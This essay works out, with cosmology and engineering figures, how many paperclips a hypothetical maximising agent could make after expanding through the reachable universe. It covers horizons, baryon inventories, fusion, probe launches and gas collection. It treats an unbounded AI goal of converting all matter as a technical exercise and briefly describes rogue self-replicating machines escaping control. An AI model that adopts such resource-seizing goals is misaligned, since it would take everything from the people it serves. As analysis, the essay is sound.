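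Hanson and colleagues fitted their model of expanding civilisations to the history of life on Earth, the date of our own arrival, and the absence of visible aliens. They estimated that each civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. If their count and Ord's cover similar kinds of galaxy, a single agent would get between one part in 200,000 and one part in 670 of the 20 billion galaxies in Ord's affectable universe. Rivals would then lower the cap on objects by more than slowing the agent's expansion from 99% to 12% of light speed would.

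This large reduction rests on a rather fragile argument. If planets around small, long-lived stars rarely support intelligent life, humanity is not especially early, and we don't need a deadline to explain its timing. The absence of visible aliens doesn't settle the matter either. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that probes travelling at 99% of light speed could have reached us by now from 388 million bright galaxies if they had left five billion years ago. None seems to have arrived, which suggests that expanding civilisations are rare. But at the galaxy density Armstrong and Sandberg assume, the affectable universe contains about eighteen times that many bright galaxies, so several rivals could be starting out elsewhere.

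We might have little or no warning of another civilisation expanding towards us. Ord explains that a civilisation expanding at half the speed of light would already be halfway here when its first light reached us. At 90% of the speed of light, it would have covered nine tenths of the distance, so if it had started a billion light years away, we would have only about 110 million years' warning. It could also hide by delaying any visible engineering in each galaxy until the resulting light could no longer reveal its presence.

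An estimate that assumes the agent has no rivals is therefore an upper limit. Multiplying it by the share from Hanson and colleagues' model gives an estimate for a universe with rivals. Averaging the two would require a probability that their model is right, and nobody can give one with much confidence.

### If dark energy is changing

The horizon depends on how dark energy will behave in the future, and measurements can only show how it has behaved so far. Ord, writing in 2021, said that the evidence put w within about 10% of −1. Even within that range the reach varies considerably. Keeping today's expansion rate and densities as Ord has them, and changing only w, the integral gives:

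| Constant value of w | Reach of light (billion light years) | Volume compared with the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | 14.3 | 0.65 |
| −1 (standard model) | 16.5 | 1 |
| −0.9 | 19.4 | 1.6 |
| −0.8 | 23.7 | 3.0 |
| −1/3 or above | no limit | no limit |

If w is below −1, the reachable region would be smaller, and the accelerating expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms. Cosmologists call this ending the Big Rip. It would also destroy any surviving clips, which would matter a great deal to an agent counting object-years. Davis considers this ending unlikely because theories that allow it tend to be unstable.

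Davis mentions two hints from 2024 that w may be changing. One came from the Dark Energy Survey, which estimates distances from the brightness of exploding stars, or supernovae. The other came from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona, which uses a characteristic spacing in the distribution of galaxies as a ruler.

In March 2025, the DESI collaboration reported on its first three years of observations. Combined with data on the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe, these observations favoured changing dark energy over the standard model's constant dark energy by 3.1 standard deviations. Adding supernova data changed the figure to between 2.8 and 4.2, depending on which of three catalogues the collaboration used. If dark energy is constant and the error estimates are sound, chance would produce a result of at least 2.8 about once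 in 200 attempts and one of at least 4.2 about once in 37,000. Physicists usually wait for 5 before claiming a discovery.

The disagreement between the supernova catalogues is a good reason for caution. The figure of 4.2 came from the Dark Energy Survey's catalogue, and it fell to 3.2 when the survey's team recalibrated those supernovae later in 2025. The best fits also have w below −1 in the distant past, which is impossible in the simplest theories of changing dark energy. The evidence makes a constant w less secure than it was when Ord wrote, but it is far too weak to justify abandoning the figure of 16.5 billion light years.

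Even if the change were confirmed, we would not know where the horizon is. Analysts commonly describe a changing w with the formula w(a) = w₀ + w_a(1 − a), where w₀ is today's value and w_a sets how quickly it changes. One of the 2025 fits gives roughly w₀ = −0.75 and w_a = −0.86. In this fit, w rises above −1/3 by the time distances are 1.5 times what they are today. Dark energy then fades away, the expansion begins to slow, and there is no horizon. But the formula is a convenient way of summarising the past, and another curve that fits the same data could level off at −0.8. The horizon would then remain, but farther away, with perhaps three times the volume inside it.

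*Accelerating Universe and Event Horizon* points out that acceleration today does not guarantee a horizon, because some mechanism could end the acceleration. Losing the horizon might not help the agent, though. *Accelerating Universe Without Event Horizon* describes a universe in which a small negative cosmological constant, a form of dark energy that pulls inwards, removes the horizon. That universe later collapses, which would give the agent a deadline.

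If the universe's expansion slowed but never reversed, light could pass any number of galaxies, so there would be no limit to the size of the region the agent could reach. Ord doubts that this would make the agent's resources infinite. Many physicists suspect that matter eventually decays, in which case an agent arriving late enough would find only stray particles, and might use more energy gathering them than it could get from them. The agent would also eventually meet rivals. In an endless universe, if a planet has any chance above zero of producing an expanding civilisation, others exist somewhere, and their territories would eventually surround the agent's.

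## Turning the reachable volume into mass and atoms

If space expands as the standard model predicts and no rivals interfere, an agent travelling at almost the speed of light can reach matter up to 16.5 billion light years away. The mass of ordinary matter in that region is the M in N = M × f / m. The calculations here set f to 1, which assumes the agent wastes nothing, so they give upper limits.

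### From light years to paperclips

A light year is 9.46 × 10^15 metres, which makes the radius 1.56 × 10^26 metres and the volume

V = 4/3 × π × (1.56 × 10^26)³ ≈ 1.6 × 10^79 cubic metres.

Cosmologists usually report the density of ordinary matter as a number called Ω_b h². Ω_b is the density of ordinary matter divided by the critical density, the average density at which space is flat on the largest scales. The expansion rate enters through h, its value in units of 100 kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is 3.26 million light years). Since the critical density is 1.88 × 10^−26 × h² kilograms per cubic metre, multiplying the reported number by 1.88 × 10^−26 gives the density of ordinary matter directly, whatever the expansion rate. Fukugita and Peebles, in *The Cosmic Energy Inventory* (2004), adopted a value of 0.0225, so the density is

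0.0225 × 1.88 × 10^−26 ≈ 4.2 × 10^−28 kilograms per cubic metre,

or about one proton or neutron for every four cubic metres of space. The mass is then

M = 1.6 × 10^79 × 4.2 × 10^−28 ≈ 6.7 × 10^51 kilograms.

At one gram each, that would make 6.7 × 10^54 paperclips, about 10^27 times as many as the Earth would. The same mass gives very different totals for other objects:

| Object | Mass of one (kg) | Number from 6.7 × 10^51 kg |
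|---|---|---|
| Proton or neutron | 1.67 × 10^−27 | 4.0 × 10^78 |
| Atom, in today's mixture of hydrogen and helium | 2.05 × 10^−27 (average) | 3.3 × 10^78 |
| Carbon atom | 2.0 × 10^−26 | 3.4 × 10^77 |
| Iron atom | 9.3 × 10^−26 | 7.2 × 10^76 |
| Clip of 1,000 iron atoms | 9.3 × 10^−23 | 7.2 × 10^73 |
| One-gram clip | 10^−3 | 6.7 × 10^54 |

The second row counts a bare nucleus as an atom, since most of the gas in the universe has lost its electrons. Turning all the hydrogen and helium into iron would leave about 1/45 as many atoms, because an iron nucleus contains 56 protons and neutrons. But it would hardly change the number of one-gram clips, because fusion doesn't use up protons and neutrons and releases less than 1% of the mass as energy. An agent maximising the number of atoms would instead break up its helium to make hydrogen.

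For an agent that keeps to half the speed of light, M falls to an eighth of this, about 8 × 10^50 kilograms.

The density of ordinary matter is now one of the safer inputs. Fukugita and Peebles chose a value close to the average of two measurements. The cosmic microwave background and a large galaxy survey gave 0.023, and the amount of deuterium (heavy hydrogen) surviving from the first minutes after the Big Bang gave 0.0214. They set aside a third measurement, from helium, of only 0.013, which would reduce the number of clips by about 40%. They did so because the amount of helium barely depends on the density of ordinary matter, so a small error in measuring helium becomes a large error in the density. The Planck satellite's later value, 0.0224, is almost the same as theirs.

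In 1998, Fukugita, Hogan and Peebles added up the ordinary matter that astronomers could find or infer in *The Cosmic Baryon Budget*. Their total was between 0.7% and 4.1% of the critical density, with a best guess of 2.1%. An object cap based on that guess would have been less than half the present figure, with a sixfold range between the low and high estimates.

### Why dark matter and dark energy don't count

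Most of the region's contents are not ordinary matter. Ord puts the region's total energy at the equivalent of about 10^53 kilograms, of which 69% is dark energy. Nearly all the rest is matter, and Fukugita and Peebles estimate that the total mass of matter is 6.1 times that of ordinary matter. That makes about 4.1 × 10^52 kilograms of matter, including 3.4 × 10^52 kilograms of dark matter.

As far as anyone knows, dark matter affects ordinary matter only through gravity. It doesn't form chemical bonds, so it can't become wire, and it would pass through any machine built to bend it. No known process turns dark matter into protons and neutrons, but if the agent found one, it could make about 4 × 10^55 clips, six times as many as before.

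Mistakenly counting dark matter causes a larger error for a single galaxy than for the whole region. Ordinary matter is about 16% of all matter on average, but Sandberg and Manheim give 6.5% for the Milky Way. The percentages differ because most ordinary matter lies outside galaxies.

The estimate leaves out dark energy because nobody knows how to extract usable energy from it either. Ord points out that if anyone could, the supply would eventually far exceed every other source. Including dark energy would also mean that M had no fixed value. Its density stays constant in the standard model, so the amount in a region that expands with space grows eightfold every time distances double.

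### Where the ordinary matter is

The figure of 6.7 × 10^54 clips assumes that the agent can collect all the ordinary matter. Most of that matter is gas too thin to see in an ordinary photograph. The table compares the inventory that Fukugita and Peebles published in 2004 with one from 2024. The last column shows how many one-gram clips the agent could make from each kind of matter alone, using the 2024 shares.

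| Form of ordinary matter | Share, 2004 | Share, 2024 | One-gram clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas between galaxies | 36% | 76% | 5 × 10^54 |
| Gas around galaxies and in small groups of them | 53% | 14% | 9 × 10^53 |
| Hot gas in clusters of galaxies | 4% | 4% | 2.5 × 10^53 |
| Stars and their remnants | 6% | 4–7% | 3–5 × 10^53 |
| Cold gas inside galaxies | 2% | 1% | 7 × 10^52 |

In 2004 the amount of thin gas in the first two rows was largely inferred. Astronomers knew roughly how much ordinary matter there should be, and Fukugita and Peebles counted whatever they could not find elsewhere as thin gas.

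The newer inventory comes from *A gas-rich cosmic web revealed by the partitioning of the missing baryons* (Connor, Ravi and colleagues, 2024), which measured the gas using fast radio bursts, very short flashes of radio waves from distant galaxies. Free electrons in the gas delay long radio waves more than short ones, so the spread in arrival times shows how many electrons the flash has passed. The team assembled 69 bursts whose home galaxies, and therefore distances, were known.

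The delays also indicate where the gas is. If most of it were close to galaxies, a burst that missed every galaxy on its way to Earth would arrive with only a short delay. Connor and colleagues found that all of their more distant bursts had substantial delays for their distance, so there must be a lot of gas between galaxies. They put the share there at 76%, give or take about ten percentage points. This split relies on a single computer simulation of how gas and galaxies develop, and they widened their margin of error to allow for that. The 14% in the second row is what remains after subtracting the other rows, so it is even less certain.

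A simpler analysis using only the average delay found that 94% of ordinary matter is thin, ionised gas, with an uncertainty of five percentage points. The team also used the delays to estimate the total density of ordinary matter. Their estimate was about 11% higher than Fukugita and Peebles's, a difference within the margin of error, and would raise the number of clips to about 7.5 × 10^54.

Moving so much gas from around galaxies into the space between them doesn't change the total, but it makes the gas harder to collect. At today's average density, gathering enough intergalactic gas for a one-gram clip would mean emptying a cube of space about 150,000 kilometres on each side, more than eleven times the Earth's diameter. The gas will also get thinner as space expands. Ord suspects it may be impossible to use. He says thin gas and dark matter together make up 98% of all matter. The remaining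 2% would make about 8 × 10^53 clips.

An agent that used only stars would be limited to about 4 × 10^53. The main uncertainty is the number of very small stars, which contribute a lot of mass but little light. Astronomers estimate the mass of a galaxy's stars from its brightness, so they have to assume how many faint stars accompany each bright one. One traditional assumption puts as much as 14% of ordinary matter in stars. The radio bursts provide a check that doesn't depend on starlight. Connor and colleagues subtracted the gas from the total ordinary matter and concluded that stars probably hold no more than 9%.

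The estimate for stars has been more stable than the estimate for ordinary matter as a whole. In 1998 Fukugita and colleagues estimated that stars held about 17% of ordinary matter, nearly three times the share in the 2004 inventory. But their total for ordinary matter was less than half the 2004 total, so the estimated mass of stars fell by only about a quarter.

### Existing iron and iron made by fusion

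Very little of this matter is iron. The Big Bang left about three quarters hydrogen and one quarter helium by mass, and stars have since turned only about 1% of it into heavier elements that the agent might use. Most of these elements are in dead stars, according to *Cosmic Matter Distribution*, an earlier survey. White dwarfs, the dense remains of stars like the Sun, make up about 0.8% of ordinary matter and consist mainly of carbon and oxygen.

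We can estimate how much iron already exists by adding the amounts in living stars and in gas. Iron makes up about 0.13% of the Sun's mass and roughly a tenth of the mass of its elements heavier than helium. Living stars hold about 5% of ordinary matter, so if they resemble the Sun, their iron is about 6 parts in 100,000 of ordinary matter. For gas, the survey's figures give about 4 million solar masses of heavy elements per cubic megaparsec, out of roughly 6 billion of ordinary matter. If a tenth of those heavy elements are iron, the gas adds another 6 parts in 100,000.

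Together these sources contain about 8 × 10^47 kilograms of iron, enough for 8 × 10^50 one-gram clips. That is about eight thousand times fewer than the agent could make from all ordinary matter. The most uncertain number is the amount of heavy elements in the thinnest gas. Little is known about it, so the survey assumes a hundredth of the Sun's proportion. If the true proportion were a tenth of the Sun's, the total would roughly double.

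Planets would add very little, even though the Earth is about a third iron. Fukugita and Peebles estimate that planets contribute about a millionth of the critical density, and hope this is right to within a factor of ten. Even if all planets were solid iron, they would make only 1.5 × 10^50 clips.

An agent that wanted diamond would be less limited by the existing supply of atoms than the paperclip maker, because white dwarfs contain so much carbon. If carbon makes up between a third and a half of their mass, they hold about 10^75 carbon atoms. Converting all ordinary matter into carbon would yield 3.4 × 10^77 atoms, a few hundred times as many. The corresponding ratio for the paperclip maker is several thousand.

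The shortage of iron is an engineering limit, not a physical one. Massive stars fuse hydrogen into helium and then, in stages, into iron, and the process releases energy overall. An agent that could control the same process would be short of iron only until it had built the equipment. The object cap therefore remains 6.7 × 10^54 clips. The lower figure of 8 × 10^50 applies to an agent that can mine and refine but can't change one element into another.

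### Checking a published figure

The quickest way to check someone else's count is to multiply it by the mass of one object to get the total mass. Sandberg and Manheim's 2 × 10^43 bananas have a total mass of 3 × 10^42 kilograms, equal to that of the Milky Way including its dark matter, while their 3 × 10^45 blueberries have only half that mass.

Elsewhere in the paper, Sandberg and Manheim use the right mass. They estimate that the galaxy could store 9.3 × 10^66 bits if it were all turned into carbon and each atom held one bit. Those atoms would weigh 1.9 × 10^41 kilograms, which matches the mass of the galaxy's ordinary matter. Making bananas from that matter would require fusion, because a banana is mostly oxygen and carbon.

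Multiplying the results compounds errors like these. Sandberg and Manheim imagine a person who would not give up a human life for any number of bananas, or a banana for any number of blueberries. They multiply the largest possible numbers of each fruit and calculate that this person need not value a life at more than about 6 × 10^88 blueberries. Counting only ordinary matter and correcting the number of blueberries gives 5 × 10^86, which is more than a hundred times smaller. Their conclusion that the value is finite and less than a googol (10^100) holds either way.

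The formula for the wider universe multiplies the reachable volume by the density of matter. When used to count objects, it gives about four times too much material. It places the edge of the reachable region at 14.5 billion light years, which leaves out about a third of the volume, but it also includes dark matter in the density, which is a much larger error in the opposite direction.

Ord's count of stars fails the same test. He says the affectable universe contains between 10^21 and 10^23 stars, with an average mass half that of the Sun. At the upper end, those stars would weigh 10^53 kilograms, as much as everything in the region, including dark energy. Even 10^21 stars would need about 15% of the region's ordinary matter, well above the limit from the radio bursts. The inventory suggests about 4 × 10^20 stars, or an average of 20 billion in each of Ord's 20 billion galaxies.

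A published figure can also look right by coincidence. The University of Illinois' *Lots and Lots of Atoms in the Universe* (2007) answers a sixteen-year-old who could not convince his friends that the universe contains fewer than a googol atoms. An astrophysicist there multiplied the microwave background's 411 photons per cubic centimetre by a volume of 3 × 10^85 cubic centimetres, then by 3 × 10^−10 protons and neutrons per photon, and got about 3 × 10^78 protons and neutrons.

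That is close to the 4.0 × 10^78 calculated above, but he was estimating the number in the observable universe, which has 22 times the volume of the affectable universe. His volume corresponds to a radius of about 20 billion light years, less than half of Ord's 46.4 billion. His ratio of protons and neutrons to photons is also about half the current value of 6 × 10^−10, which comes from one proton or neutron per four cubic metres and 411 million photons per cubic metre. Correcting both gives about 9 × 10^79 protons and neutrons in the observable universe, thirty times his figure. A googol is still about 10^20 times larger, so the student was right.

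## Subtracting the cost of energy, travel and machinery

The total of 6.7 × 10^54 one-gram clips assumes that f, the fraction of the matter that ends up in clips, is 1. To estimate a more realistic f, we can split it into four shares:

f = C × E × T × K

C is the share of the ordinary matter that the agent collects. E is the share of the collected mass that remains after nuclear fusion, T is the share that remains after transport, and K is the share of the rest that goes into clips instead of machinery. These shares multiply to give f, so f can't be larger than the smallest of them. If an agent collects only a twentieth of the matter, f is at most 0.05, however good its engines and factories are.

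### Why making iron pays for itself

The energy from fusing hydrogen into iron comes from a small loss of mass. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, gives the mass of a hydrogen atom as 1.007825 atomic mass units, so 56 of them weigh 56.438. An atom of the commonest kind of iron, which contains 56 protons and neutrons, weighs only 55.935. The share of the mass that becomes energy is

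(56.438 − 55.935) / 56.438 ≈ 0.0089,

or about 8 × 10^14 joules for every kilogram of hydrogen. Four fifths of this comes from the first step, in which hydrogen becomes helium. A quarter of the matter is helium already, so the average yield is about 6.4 × 10^14 joules per kilogram and the loss of mass is about 0.7%. That makes E about 0.993.

Removing matter from a star takes far less energy than this. *Lazarus Stars* (Scoggins and Kipping, 2022) studies star lifting, the removal of gas from a star to make it last longer. Moving a kilogram from a star's surface to a great distance takes G × M / R joules, where G is the gravitational constant and M and R are the star's mass and radius. For the Sun this is about 2 × 10^11 joules, and fusing the kilogram releases more than 3,000 times as much. The paper also quotes a separate estimate for driving gas off with lasers, which is about a hundred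 times higher but still only 3% of the energy from fusion.

If the agent used all of the Sun's present output to lift material off it, it could take the Sun apart in about 30 million years. The Sun would dim as it lost mass, but the agent could make up the difference by fusing some of the hydrogen it had removed. Its difficulty would be getting rid of excess energy. A furnace as bright as the Sun is now would need about 100 billion years to radiate away the heat from turning the whole Sun into iron.

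Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) calculate in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a star loses only about 0.07% of its mass as light over its lifetime, so the agent loses very little if stars shine unattended until it arrives. More is lost to black holes, which end up with about 2.5% of the matter that goes into new stars. They suggest adding dust to gas clouds so that the clouds break up into smaller stars, which don't collapse into black holes.

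Making most other products would also release more energy than it used if the agent started with hydrogen. Turning hydrogen into gold or uranium releases more than 0.7% of its mass as energy, even though building nuclei heavier than iron absorbs energy. Making gold from iron uses more energy than it releases.

Energy is a bigger obstacle for an agent maximising the number of atoms. It could get four hydrogen atoms from each helium atom, but splitting a kilogram of helium takes about 6.4 × 10^14 joules. Fusing enough hydrogen into iron to supply that energy would destroy slightly more atoms than the splitting created, so the agent would need another source of energy. Antimatter clips would take even more energy. Making a kilogram of antimatter takes at least 1.8 × 10^17 joules, because a kilogram of ordinary matter appears alongside it. The agent would have to turn about 280 kilograms of hydrogen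 and helium into iron to supply that energy.

### Launching the probes

The agent also has to send machines to other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg worked out how to do this from a single solar system, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and throw material into space, where factories turn it into mirrors. The mirrors collect more sunlight and beam power back to the mines. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes useful power, a tenth of that power goes into launching material, and each batch takes five years to process. Growth is exponential, so Mercury is used up in 31 years, most of it in the last four. Half the planet's mass becomes a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate collectors orbiting the Sun.

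Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, which lands on an asteroid or planet and builds copies of itself and anything else the agent needs. No such machine exists. Armstrong and Sandberg chose the mass by comparing the replicator to acorns, the smallest of which weigh about a gram and grow into trees that make more acorns. Their upper limit was 500 tonnes, the mass of the replicator in a cautious 1980 design.

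Magnetic guns or lasers powered by the swarm supply the launch speed, so the probe needs fuel only for braking. The relativistic rocket equation gives the mass it must start with:

m₀ = m₁ × exp[artanh(v/c) / u]

Here m₁ is the mass of the replicator, v is the speed it must lose, c is the speed of light and u is the effective exhaust speed as a fraction of c. Artanh is the inverse of the hyperbolic tangent, and artanh(v/c) grows without limit as v approaches c. Armstrong and Sandberg put u at 0.040 for nuclear fission, 0.084 for fusion and 0.567 for antimatter. Because u is in the exponent, a fuel with a low u requires a huge starting mass at high speed. With fission, stopping 30 grams from half the speed of light takes about 31 tonnes, and stopping it from 99% would take a probe heavier than Jupiter.

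They therefore matched each rocket to a suitable speed:

| Braking rocket | Launch speed | Mass of a probe | Probes per galaxy | Mass of all probes (kg) | Time to power the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 2 | 8 × 10^12 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 2 | 2.3 × 10^13 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 40 | 8 × 10^11 | 2.3 hours |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 40 | 1.7 × 10^11 | 24 minutes |

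In the last row, the expansion of space slows the probes, which works only for distant galaxies. The launch times are for a whole swarm used only for launching, and they allow for losses in the collectors and guns.

The heaviest fleet, the fusion fleet, weighs about as much as an asteroid two or three kilometres across. For every 30 tonnes the agent sends, it can gain a galaxy and the surrounding gas, typically more than 10^41 kilograms. With 500-tonne replicators, the fusion fleet would weigh about a thousandth as much as Mercury, and powering the launch would take 11,400 years. T is therefore practically 1 for an agent that leaves its clips in the galaxies where it makes them.

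Armstrong and Sandberg considered their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust the weakest part of the design. They assume the fission rocket extracts 90% of the energy theoretically available from its uranium, but put current reactor designs at just over 50%. An efficiency of 50% would raise the probe's mass from 31 tonnes to about 3,400, according to the rocket equation.

A speck of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit a probe travelling at 99% of light speed with the energy of a grenade. The chance of avoiding every such speck falls exponentially with distance. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that the agent would have to launch about 31 probes towards the furthest galaxies for one to arrive, and rounded this up to 40. With ten times as much dust, it would need 31^10 probes, or nearly 10^15, and powering the launch would take hundreds of millions of years. The agent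 could avoid most of that increase by travelling in shorter hops, since a probe that goes a tenth of the distance meets a tenth of the dust.

Harry doubts that anyone could maintain a large Dyson swarm for long, because the collectors need constant guidance to prevent one collision from setting off many others. Armstrong and Sandberg expected small course corrections to be enough. Harry's objection is serious for a civilisation that depends on its swarm for billions of years, but much less so for an agent that needs it for a few hours. If any of these doubts are correct, the probes would still be too light to affect f, but the agent might be unable to reach other galaxies, in which case M would be far smaller.

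### Collecting the thin gas

The largest uncertainty in f comes from C, particularly from how much thin gas the agent can collect. Without that gas, C is only about 0.05. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 124 fast radio bursts, nearly twice as many as Connor and colleagues, and confirmed that thin gas makes up more than 90% of ordinary matter (*Constraining the Baryon Fraction in Extragalactic Diffuse Ionized Gas*).

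Gravity will collect some of this gas without help. Nagamine and Loeb, in *Future Evolution of the Intergalactic Medium*, simulated the gas for the next 84 billion years. The share held in haloes, the clumps of dark matter around galaxies and clusters, rose from about 20% to about 40% and then stopped rising, because the expansion of space had pulled the rest too far away. A looser definition of what counts as bound gives 58%. The simulation was too coarse to follow star formation in detail, but its present-day share in haloes is close to the share of matter that Connor and colleagues find outside intergalactic space.

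If the agent waited, about 40% of the gas would therefore be near galaxies, although much of it would still be hot and thin. The other 60% would keep thinning forever, so the agent would have to collect it early.

One way to collect gas is to sweep it up with magnetic fields. Harry proposes doing this at Jupiter, where lasers would ionise the passing interstellar gas and an artificial magnetic field would guide it down to the planet. He estimates this would capture 300 kilograms a second. He puts the power needed at 3% of what fusing the gas would provide, though by his own figure for fusion it should be about 13%. The power needed would still be less than 3% of what turning the gas into iron would provide.

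The gas between galaxies is already ionised, so the agent wouldn't need the lasers. But this gas is at least several hundred thousand times thinner than the gas near the Sun, so the same collector would gather less than a gram a second, which isn't enough to make one clip per second.

Moving the collector faster would help only up to a point. The collector has to accelerate each kilogram of gas to its own speed, and maintaining a speed of v metres per second while doing so takes v² joules per kilogram. At 1% of light speed, this is 9 × 10^12 joules, a little over 1% of the energy the agent gets by fusing the gas into iron. Above about 8% of light speed, collecting the gas takes more energy than fusing it releases.

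The size of the collectors is a harder problem. At the galaxy density Ord uses, each galaxy's share of space is equal to about 1,100 cubes, each a million light years on a side. To sweep that volume in ten billion years at 1% of light speed, the collectors would need a combined opening more than three million light years across, more than the distance to the Andromeda galaxy. Nobody has designed anything like this, but no known law of physics forbids it, so the upper estimate of C has to include nearly all the gas.

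### Bringing everything to one place

An agent whose goal required a single collection would have to haul matter home against the expansion of space.

Sandberg and colleagues estimated how much matter would be left after the journey. Matter at a distance r recedes at H₀ × r, where H₀ is today's expansion rate, and a rocket must cancel at least that speed. A rocket that uses light as its exhaust, the best possible choice, keeps √[(1 − x)/(1 + x)] of its mass, where x is its change of speed as a fraction of light speed. It keeps 58% when x is a half. Matter 14.4 billion light years away recedes at the speed of light, so nothing from beyond that distance could return. Averaged over all the matter within that distance, the share that arrives is 3π/4 − 2, or about 35%.

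That yield requires machines to be at every galaxy already. If they first have to travel there from home, even at light speed, the round-trip limit of 8.2 billion light years applies and the yield drops to 7.7% of the matter in the original sphere. The original sphere fills only about two thirds of the affectable universe, so the yield is about 5% of M.

Both yields depend on engines that turn mass completely into light and can use every kind of matter as fuel, including dark matter. They also leave out braking on arrival and the further acceleration of the universe's expansion. With Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion rocket, a load that had to change speed by half the speed of light would keep about 0.15% of its mass, compared with 58% if the engine turned mass completely into light. Sandberg and colleagues say the yield would fall by a factor of about 100 if thin gas and dark matter could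 not power the move.

In *Life Versus Dark Energy*, Hooper (2018) considers moving whole stars. A civilisation would surround each star with collectors and use its light to propel it towards home. At speeds of up to 10% of light speed, it could harvest stars from as far as about 50 million parsecs (160 million light years) away. Hooper calculates that, 30 billion years from now, this would increase the starlight available in the Local Group several thousand times. He assumes that all the energy collected goes into the star's motion, but does not specify a method. Reflecting the light in one direction would be far too weak. After a billion years, it would give a Sun-like star less than a hundredth of the speed it would reach if all the energy went into its motion.

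The best targets in Hooper's plan have between 0.2 and 1 times the Sun's mass. Lighter stars are too dim to accelerate quickly enough, and heavier ones burn out on the way. Burning out would matter less to a clip-maker, which could still use the star's remains. But even if it collected every star within 50 million parsecs, that region is only about a millionth of the affectable universe. Hooper's method therefore suits an agent that needs starlight at home much better than one that needs matter.

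### Why the clips can't go in one heap

Storing the clips would also be a problem, because a large enough heap crushes itself. Lineweaver and Norman (2010), in *The Potato Radius*, explain why small asteroids are lumpy and large ones are round. The pressure from gravity grows with the square of a body's radius, while the strength of its material stays the same, so above a certain size the lumps sink. Their formula is

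R ≈ 240 km × √(σ / 10 MPa) / (ρ / 2.5 g/cm³),

where σ is the strength of the material in megapascals (MPa) and ρ is its density. It fits the observed change at a radius of 200 to 300 kilometres. The physicist M. E. Caplan (not the economist) gets the same range from the height of mountains in *Calculating the Potato Radius of Asteroids using the Height of Mt. Everest* (2015).

For ordinary steel, with a strength of about 250 MPa and a density of 7.9 g/cm³, the formula gives 380 kilometres. A heap of clips would fail at a much smaller size, because it is mostly empty space and the wire bends easily. If we guess that the heap weighs a tonne per cubic metre and crumples under one atmosphere of pressure, Lineweaver and Norman's equation for the pressure inside a body puts the largest safe radius at about 27 kilometres. Such a heap would hold about 8 × 10^19 clips, so the agent would need nearly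 10^35 heaps to store all 6.7 × 10^54.

The heaps would also have to stay far apart. A mass M becomes a black hole if it all fits inside a radius of 2GM/c². For 6.7 × 10^51 kilograms, that radius is

2 × 6.67 × 10^−11 × 6.7 × 10^51 / (3 × 10^8)² ≈ 10^25 metres,

or about a billion light years. Clips spread evenly through a sphere of that size would have one clip in every cube 8,500 kilometres on a side, and they would still form a black hole.

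The same limit applies to the matter that the civilisation in Sandberg and colleagues' paper brings home. Their yield of 7.7% comes to 1.9 × 10^51 kilograms, including dark matter, and they take a typical supercluster of galaxies to have a radius of 50 million parsecs. A region of that size becomes a black hole at about 10^51 kilograms, so it could not hold all of this matter. An agent that leaves its clips scattered among the galaxies avoids the problem and loses nothing in storage.

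### Machinery, and machines that stop making clips

The last share, K, depends on how much matter the agent leaves in machines. In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun suspects that a world devoted to making paperclips would be surprisingly rich. It would need mines, spacecraft, power stations and enough intelligence to coordinate them. Science and engineering would flourish, and if creative thought depends on play and art, those might flourish too.

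An economy can be rich without needing much mass for its equipment. Armstrong and Sandberg's Dyson swarm could be built from half of Mercury, which is less than a ten-millionth of the Sun's mass. Factories can also be light if they run for a long time. A factory that makes its own weight in clips every year for a million years is only a millionth as heavy as its output. An agent with less time would need more machinery, but it could turn much of that machinery into clips before it finished.

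Arun also describes a more serious threat to K. Without a central authority, machines that used slightly more of their resources to copy themselves and slightly less to make clips would gradually take over. Clip-making might survive for a while as a useless behaviour and then disappear. A central controller could remove most of these rogue machines, which Arun compares to cancer cells, but it might tolerate some if hunting them down used more resources than it saved.

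Such a takeover would be hardest to prevent in distant galaxies. Olson calculates that settlements in most of a fast-spreading civilisation's territory can never send a signal home, so they would have to police themselves. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan reduces the risk by sending probes directly to their targets, which leaves every colony at most two steps of settlement from its origin. After landing, a 30-gram replicator would still need about 106 doublings to match the Sun's mass, although it could stop doubling much earlier and run its factories for longer. Errors could occur at every doubling, but the agent could check each new machine against a stored design. Nobody knows how well such checks would work over billions of years.

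### Low, middle and high estimates

The table combines these shares for an agent that leaves its clips where it makes them. The values of K are guesses.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, matter collected | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| E, mass left after fusion | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| T, mass left after transport | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| K, share that goes into clips | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| **f** | **0.02** | **0.2** | **0.9** |
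| One-gram clips | 1.3 × 10^53 | 1.3 × 10^54 | 6 × 10^54 |

In the low case, the agent uses only stars, estimated at the bottom of Connor and colleagues' range, and loses half of that matter to abandoned or rogue machines. The middle case adds half of the gas that gravity gathers around galaxies and clusters. The high case requires the agent to collect nearly all the gas before it thins out.

The high estimate is about 45 times the low one. Most of that range comes from C, and K accounts for only a factor of two. An agent that couldn't fuse hydrogen would have an f of about 0.0001, far below the values in the table, because it would have to rely on existing iron. One that had to bring all its matter home would keep about 5% of it even with perfect engines, which would reduce the high estimate to about 3 × 10^53 clips.

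## Allowing for matter that is used more than once

The formula N = M × f / m uses each kilogram once. But an agent could run a factory for a million years and then cut it up for clips, or melt down a clip and make another from the same steel. Sandberg and Manheim similarly argue that a limit on the amount of material doesn't immediately stop wealth from growing, because people can keep rearranging the same material into better forms. For an agent pursuing a count, turning old machinery into clips can raise any of the totals, but melting good clips helps only if the agent counts every clip ever made.

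### Machines that end up as clips

If the agent can eventually turn its machinery into clips, building that machinery mostly delays those clips instead of preventing them. The high estimate of f, in which 99% of the remaining matter becomes clips, relies on this reuse.

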